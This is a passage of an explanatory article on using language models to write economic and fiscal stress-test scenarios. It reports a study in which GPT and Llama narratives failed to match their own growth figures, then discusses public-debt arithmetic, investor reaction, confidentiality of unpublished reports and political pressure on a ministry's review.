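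Each run used 30 prompts per country, with and without recent news and with and without retrieved economic profiles, for 840 attempts in total. The models had to supply figures for growth, inflation and the central bank's interest rate in late 2027, along with a written rationale and a list of vulnerable industries. Each prompt largely fixed the scenario's severity in advance by giving a range for how far growth should fall short of the IMF's projection, depending on whether the event was contained, severe or systemic. Simple rules then rejected implausible or contradictory scenarios.

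A separate calculation turned the accepted scenarios into losses on two investment portfolios. The table gives each portfolio's value at risk relative to a historical baseline. Value at risk here is the loss that a portfolio exceeds in 5% of simulated quarters.

| Measure | GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.6-luna, repeated | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios accepted, out of 840 | 838 | 838 | 744 |
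| Average growth shortfall, percentage points | 3.85 | 3.85 | 3.84 |
| Value at risk, as a multiple of the baseline | 4.06 | 4.06 | 4.28 |
| Correlation between severity of the prose and growth | −0.117 | −0.106 | −0.055 |

The last row tests whether the rationale and the numbers describe the same event. A language classifier scored how severe each rationale sounded from its text alone. If harsher rationales consistently came with deeper recessions, the correlation would be close to −1. It is −0.117, so the severity of the rationale accounts for only about 1% of the variation in growth.

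The fixed ranges could explain some of this, because numbers that barely vary cannot follow the prose closely. Soleimani therefore looked within each severity level and corrected for the narrow spread. For GPT's severe and systemic events, about 73% of its accepted scenarios, the link between the numbers and the prose remained indistinguishable from zero, but for its contained events the corrected correlations were −0.85 in the first run and −0.65 in the second. Llama's figures varied more widely but showed no link at any level. Removing the ranges from the prompts did not strengthen the overall link.

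The classifier is the weak point of this test. Nobody has compared its scores with experts' judgements, and it never classified a scenario as normal. Errors in its scores would also make a real link between the severity of the text and the growth figure look weaker, so the true link could be stronger than the test suggests. But a committee still has no good reason to assume that a grim paragraph comes with a suitably grim growth figure, so reading the text is not enough to check the numbers.

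GPT's numbers came largely from the prompts. Its average growth shortfall at each severity level was within 0.2 percentage points of the middle of the range given in the prompt, despite an instruction not to default to the middle. When Soleimani removed the ranges, the average shortfall fell from 3.85 points to 2.20. The ten scenarios with the largest losses on the main portfolio all came from one prompt, about a financial crisis spreading from emerging markets.

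Llama had a different fault. In 89.5% of its accepted scenarios, at least one change it stated differed by more than half a percentage point from the change implied by its own figures. A program found these discrepancies by subtracting one number from another, but Soleimani notes that an analyst reading the narratives would not detect them.

### What carries over to public debt

The weak link between prose and numbers matters to a finance ministry because Soleimani measured it on economic growth, before the portfolio calculation, and growth enters the debt equation directly. Suppose the ministry's baseline has nominal growth of 4%, with debt, interest and the other flows as before. GPT's average contained event cuts growth by 1.98 points and its average systemic event by 6.32. Swapping one for the other changes next year's debt ratio by about 4.1 percentage points, roughly as much as leaving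 out the guarantees, even if inflation and the primary deficit stay the same.

The finding about countries probably applies here too. The December version of the paper described the scenarios as country-specific. In the revision, Soleimani attributes most of the differences between countries to arithmetic, because the models produced similar recessions everywhere and the calculation subtracted a different IMF projection for each country. A ministry that asked for a scenario about its own economy might therefore receive a generic recession with local details in the text.

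When GPT repeated the task with the same settings, only 54% of the growth figures were identical, although the averages hardly changed. A ministry that publishes a single AI-written scenario needs to save it, because running the same prompt again may produce a different one.

The portfolio losses do not carry over to a fiscal stress test. They depend on an assumption that shares fall by 3.5% for each percentage point of lost growth, and varying this from 2% to 5% moves GPT's multiple from about 3.5 to 4.6. Soleimani's estimate of the relationship from 43 quarters of American data had the wrong sign. The paper also offers little evidence on whether giving a model more documents would improve a fiscal scenario, because in Soleimani's design the retrieved text could affect the losses almost only through the model's own figures.

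The scenarios did not include the primary deficit, guarantees, or the average interest rate on public debt (they used the central bank's rate), so the ministry would have to add these itself. Soleimani concludes that language models are better suited to describing how a shock spreads than to deciding how large it should be. The OBR's approach fits this division of work, since the OBR took its 2017 scenario from the Bank of England. A ministry could similarly have a committee set the growth and interest rates, use a language model to suggest which industries or guaranteed companies would suffer, and calculate the debt with ordinary software.

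### Markets and political pressure

Investors who lend to the government read debt estimates, so a higher estimate can affect the debt it describes if it leads them to demand higher interest. The effect usually builds slowly. If the rate on new bonds rose by one percentage point and the invented government refinanced a seventh of its debt each year, the extra interest on existing debt would be about 0.13% of GDP in the first full year and 0.9% once it had refinanced everything. The OBR warns that the longer debt rises, the greater the risk of a "sudden adverse investor reaction". That warning concerns debt itself, and it is less clear how much investors respond to a published stress test.

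A correction could be more damaging than the original figure. Investors who first heard 97.5% and then 101.5% might suspect that the ministry had hidden the guarantees and wonder what else was missing. This risk is a reason to spend an extra day on review before release, but it doesn't justify delaying a correction.

Unreleased figures also need protection, since someone could trade on them. In 2017, the OBR gave a near-final report to a named list of Treasury officials three days before publication and the final copy 24 hours before. Pasting such a report into an outside chatbot would disclose it to a provider that isn't on the list, so officials should summarise unpublished results only on ministry-approved systems.

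Political pressure can affect the wording as well as the numbers. In both its 2017 and 2026 reports, the OBR states that it came under no pressure from ministers, special advisers or officials to change its analysis or conclusions. A finance ministry's analysts can give that assurance less easily because they work for the minister, but they can still separate analysis from argument. On the day the OBR published its 2017 report, the government correctly said in a statement that the stress test illustrated a potential impact. The statement, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2017), a website that carries parliamentary records, then argued that the country would be at greater risk without a credible plan to reduce debt. Ministers are entitled to make that argument, but an AI summary that merged the two passages could present it as the OBR's finding.

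Pressure can affect a result without anyone giving an order. An official who knows the minister would prefer a figure below 100% may accept 97.5% without looking for a missing term. Reviewers therefore need to check welcome results as thoroughly as unwelcome ones.

A threshold makes this temptation worse. Politicians' attention to Reinhart and Rogoff's 90% figure shows how much influence a round number can have. The ministry could reduce the pressure by publishing, beside the result, the level of guarantee payments at which debt reaches the threshold, which is 2.5% of GDP. Officials would then gain nothing by arguing the estimate down from 4% to 3%, and readers with their own estimate of the payments could see whether it puts debt above or below the threshold.
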